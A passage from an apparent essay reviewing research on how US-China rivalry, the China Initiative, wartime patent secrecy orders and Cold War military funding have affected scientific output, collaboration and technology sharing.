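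The fall in citations may exaggerate the damage. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016. Americans with Chinese co-authors presumably had more Chinese readers to lose, so their work could have lost citations without getting worse. But several of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners, and that moving to other topics had made them less productive.

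Flynn and colleagues also found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, identified by their names, became 8% to 11% less productive after 2016. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. The changes began before the China Initiative and affected people with no professional ties to China, so Flynn and colleagues blame a sense of hostility more than any formal rule. Chinese universities were also improving quickly in those years, and although Flynn and colleagues chose comparison groups to allow for this, its influence is hard to remove completely.

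A government that cares about relative gains might accept some damage to its own science if the rival suffered more, but there is little evidence that China would suffer more than the United States. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China who had relied on American research published about as much as before. Jia and colleagues found slower growth in the most exposed life-science fields in both countries, but this is a correlation across fields. China also depends less on foreign funding. In *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding*, Miao, Larivière and colleagues (2023) calculated that if every paper with some foreign funding disappeared, the United States would lose nearly 24% of its papers and China 11%. Scientists would have written many of those papers without the foreign funding, so the figures measure dependence better than likely losses.

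The China Initiative might still have been worthwhile if it had protected valuable secrets. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, argued that the campaign had found too little illegal activity to justify the harm it did, and hardly any evidence of trade secrets reaching China early. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, which have an interest in open exchange. Nobody can count the thefts the campaign deterred, but its defenders would need some evidence of them to set against the measured losses.

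### Patents kept secret in wartime

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention without permission, and had no right of appeal. From 1941, inventors who disobeyed risked two years in prison. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, covering about one in 25 applications. The inventions kept secret included work on radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

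Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied what happened to these inventions and the firms behind them. Secret patents were more important than average, so comparing them directly with other patents would be misleading. But the government lifted most of the orders together in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy.

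Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive later citations than those filed in 1940. Patent examiners chose most of these citations, so they indicate that someone had invented something closely related, but not necessarily that the inventor had read the earlier patent. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years after the original. Secrecy seems to have delayed follow-on inventions without permanently suppressing the ideas.

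Firms with a high share of secret patent applications in a technology were less likely to patent in it afterwards, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross thinks these firms more likely did less research than kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, because the effect was strongest among small firms, while large firms should find it easier to switch to trade secrets.

Firms with government research contracts showed no clear drop in later inventions. They had a customer for their secret work and could ask permission to share it with military suppliers. Secrecy may therefore do less harm when enough trusted people can still see and use the results.

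The orders also seem to have kept inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became more common in books and other patents only from 1945. Other wartime security rules may have contributed, and foreign governments could have known about an invention even if the words for it were absent from print. The United States now uses this power much more sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 secrecy orders, or about one for every 5,000 applications.

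Gross left out patents from the Manhattan Project because most of them stayed secret after 1945. This was reasonable for measuring the effect of the mass release, but it leaves the study with little evidence on the inventions whose secrecy was easiest to justify.

### Results that are dangerous to share

The Soviet copy of the American plutonium bomb is a strong argument for keeping some results secret, even if publishing them might speed up physics. But secrecy can also give information away, as it did when Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on fission were missing.

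*Inoculating the University R&D Enterprise* (Norris, Vaughan-Naron and colleagues, 2022) argues that open American universities have become easy targets for rival states. In May 2020 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency warned research institutions that China was trying to steal work on COVID-19. That July, American prosecutors charged two hackers they said were backed by China's Ministry of State Security.

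Most of these examples involve people breaking into computers. Better security could stop some of the break-ins without ending joint research, and Norris and colleagues themselves propose certifying universities' security while keeping international cooperation. They also point out that President Reagan ordered during the Cold War that the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted as far as possible. His policy accepted that adversaries would learn something from American science.

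Paarlberg (2004), in *Knowledge as Power*, goes further and argues that openness is itself a source of military strength. He writes that American forces win conventional battles because better science gives them better weapons. That science depends on foreign talent and knowledge. European scientists who moved to the United States helped it take the scientific lead around the Second World War. In the early 2000s, two-thirds of the world's 1,222 most highly cited scientists worked in the United States and none worked in mainland China. Paarlberg feared that the tighter border controls after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would keep foreign scientists out and create a "Fortress America".

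Paarlberg shows that the United States led in science and weapons at the same time, but not that open science produced the weapons. Stealth aircraft, one of his main examples, came out of highly secret programmes, though these still needed engineers and physicists whom universities had trained in the open. A country can publish its basic research and classify its weapons designs, which is roughly the policy Reagan adopted.

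American science still depends on people born abroad. The economist Nancy Qian writes in Kellogg Insight's *Can America Win the New Race for Scientific Leadership?* (2025) that they make up more than 40% of American scientists and engineers with doctorates. If Paarlberg is right, the fall in the number of Chinese doctoral students harms America's military as well as its science. How much it harms the military depends on how many of the missing students would have stayed and worked on something useful to the armed forces.

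### When a leader gains by withholding technology

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models when a leading country should share technology that has both civilian and military uses. Each country divides its productive capacity between arms and consumer goods. In peace, each country consumes the goods it made. In conflict, all the goods go into a pool, which is divided in proportion to each country's arms.

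Better technology raises the laggard's capacity, which could mean more goods for both countries or more weapons to use against the leader. The following results come from solving the model for different laggards, assuming that the leader has a capacity of 100 and that conflict is certain.

| Laggard's capacity | Leader's consumption |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64 |
| 20 | 42 |
| 30 | 35 |
| 100 | 50 |

Laggards with a capacity of 5, 20 or 30 put everything into arms, because they have more to gain by seizing the leader's goods than by making their own. The leader would refuse to share technology with a laggard at 5, even if the technology would make the laggard an equal, because the leader's consumption would fall from 64 to 50. It would help a laggard at 20 become an equal, because the leader's consumption would rise from 42 to 50. But if that laggard could absorb only enough of the technology to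 reach 30, the leader would refuse.

The leader's choice also depends on the chance of peace. If peace and conflict are equally likely, raising the laggard from 20 to 30 increases the leader's expected consumption from 65 to about 66, so the leader shares its technology. A leader is therefore most likely to withhold technology when the gap is large, the laggard can absorb little and conflict is likely. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", because a poor country can stay poor when its rival will not help it catch up.

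They tested the model on patents that inventors took out abroad between 1995 and 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Patents flowed less often from leaders to laggards when there were sanctions, when the gap between them was larger and when the laggard could absorb less. This fits the model, but companies usually decide where to patent, and they have less reason to patent in a country where they expect few sales.

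American policy towards China fits the model less well. The United States tightened its controls as the technological gap was shrinking, whereas in the model a large gap makes withholding more attractive. A defender of the model could answer that conflict had become more likely, which the model allows for. But China, unlike the laggard in the model, can develop the technology itself, and a ban on chip sales gives it another reason to try. Withholding may therefore gain the leader less than it does in the model.

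### Who chose the subjects of American physics

In "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987), the historian Paul Forman argued that military money had redirected American physics between 1940 and 1960. In his view, sponsors had drawn physicists towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use, although the physicists thought they were choosing their own problems. One example was the maser, which amplifies microwaves and was a forerunner of the laser.

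Daniel Kevles replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that this argument assumes physics had some true course before military money diverted it. Physicists advised the military agencies and used the agencies' money for work they themselves wanted to do. Joan Bromberg later argued that the same people often worked on both devices and fundamental questions, and that each kind of work helped the other. The maser fits both accounts, because the armed services paid for Charles Townes's work on it to get shorter radio wavelengths, while Townes wanted to study molecules.

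Kaiser's research suggests that rivalry could change physics even if no sponsor chose a topic. The government wanted more physicists, so classes grew. Teachers with crowded classrooms assigned more calculations and spent less time discussing what quantum mechanics means. This partly answers Forman by shifting attention away from the sponsors' aims, but it doesn't imply that physics would have developed the same way without the Cold War.

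Physicists' recollections can't settle the dispute, because Forman argues that they misjudged their own independence. A change of sponsor would be a better test. In 1969 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that stopped the Defense Department from funding research without a direct link to a military function. Historians could compare physicists who moved from military to NSF grants with similar physicists who kept their military funding. Those who moved should have drifted towards other subjects if their sponsors had been steering them, but changed subjects little if they had been following their own interests. The comparison would need care, because the projects the Pentagon dropped were probably the least military to begin with.

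Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 American scientists who had often worked with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with other foreigners. They measured how far each scientist had moved from their old subjects by comparing the journals cited in their new and earlier papers. From 2019 the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second and moved further from their old subjects. The loss of funding is consistent with the wariness towards Chinese partners that Furnas and colleagues found in their survey experiment, though some scientists may have stopped applying.

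Many scientists changed subject before they won any new grant, so new funding does not fully explain the change. Some may have been looking for safer topics. Li and colleagues cite Gang Chen, an MIT professor who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. The Justice Department had charged him under the China Initiative and later dropped the case. Others may have lost the partners they needed for their old subject.

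Scientists who changed subject lost less funding on average, but changing did not clearly help those of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and electronic sensors, scientists were more likely to change subject, and those who did lost even more funding. Forman described rivalry drawing physicists into militarily useful work, but rivalry with China seems to be driving some scientists away from such work, which is the opposite of what a government in a technological race would want.

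### The losses and the extra money

No study measures these losses and the gains from extra funding on the same scale, but rough comparisons are possible. In the sample that Jia and colleagues used, scientists with ties to China wrote nearly half of the papers before 2019, so a 2.1% fall in their output is a loss of about 1% for the whole sample. If output rises in line with spending, a budget increase of about 1% would make up for it. These scientists also received nearly 60% of the citations, and the loss measured in citations is about 6% for the whole sample, though part of that may come from losing Chinese readers. These figures are approximate because papers with several authors count more than once.

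A break like the one in 1914 would cost far more. A field that lost a third of its output would need 50% more funding to recover it. Even that might not restore the most important discoveries, which depended heavily on contact with the best foreign research.

In the Second World War, the benefits of extra research funding probably outweighed the harm from patent secrecy. The gains that Gross and Sampat traced to research contracts lasted for decades, whereas secrecy delayed later inventions by a few years and most clearly harmed firms without contracts. The firms that lost from secrecy, including small companies that had to abandon their technology, were therefore largely different from those that gained from the funding.

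After Sputnik, the NSF's budget grew so much that losses of the size researchers have found since 2018 would have been small by comparison, and the United States kept recruiting foreign scientists. In the contest with China, American science has suffered these losses without a comparable increase in the NSF's budget. Military research has received more money, but its benefit to the wider economy remains uncertain. Estimates of the returns to military research already include the effects of keeping much of it secret, but they would not capture all the harm to a biologist who lost a Chinese collaborator.
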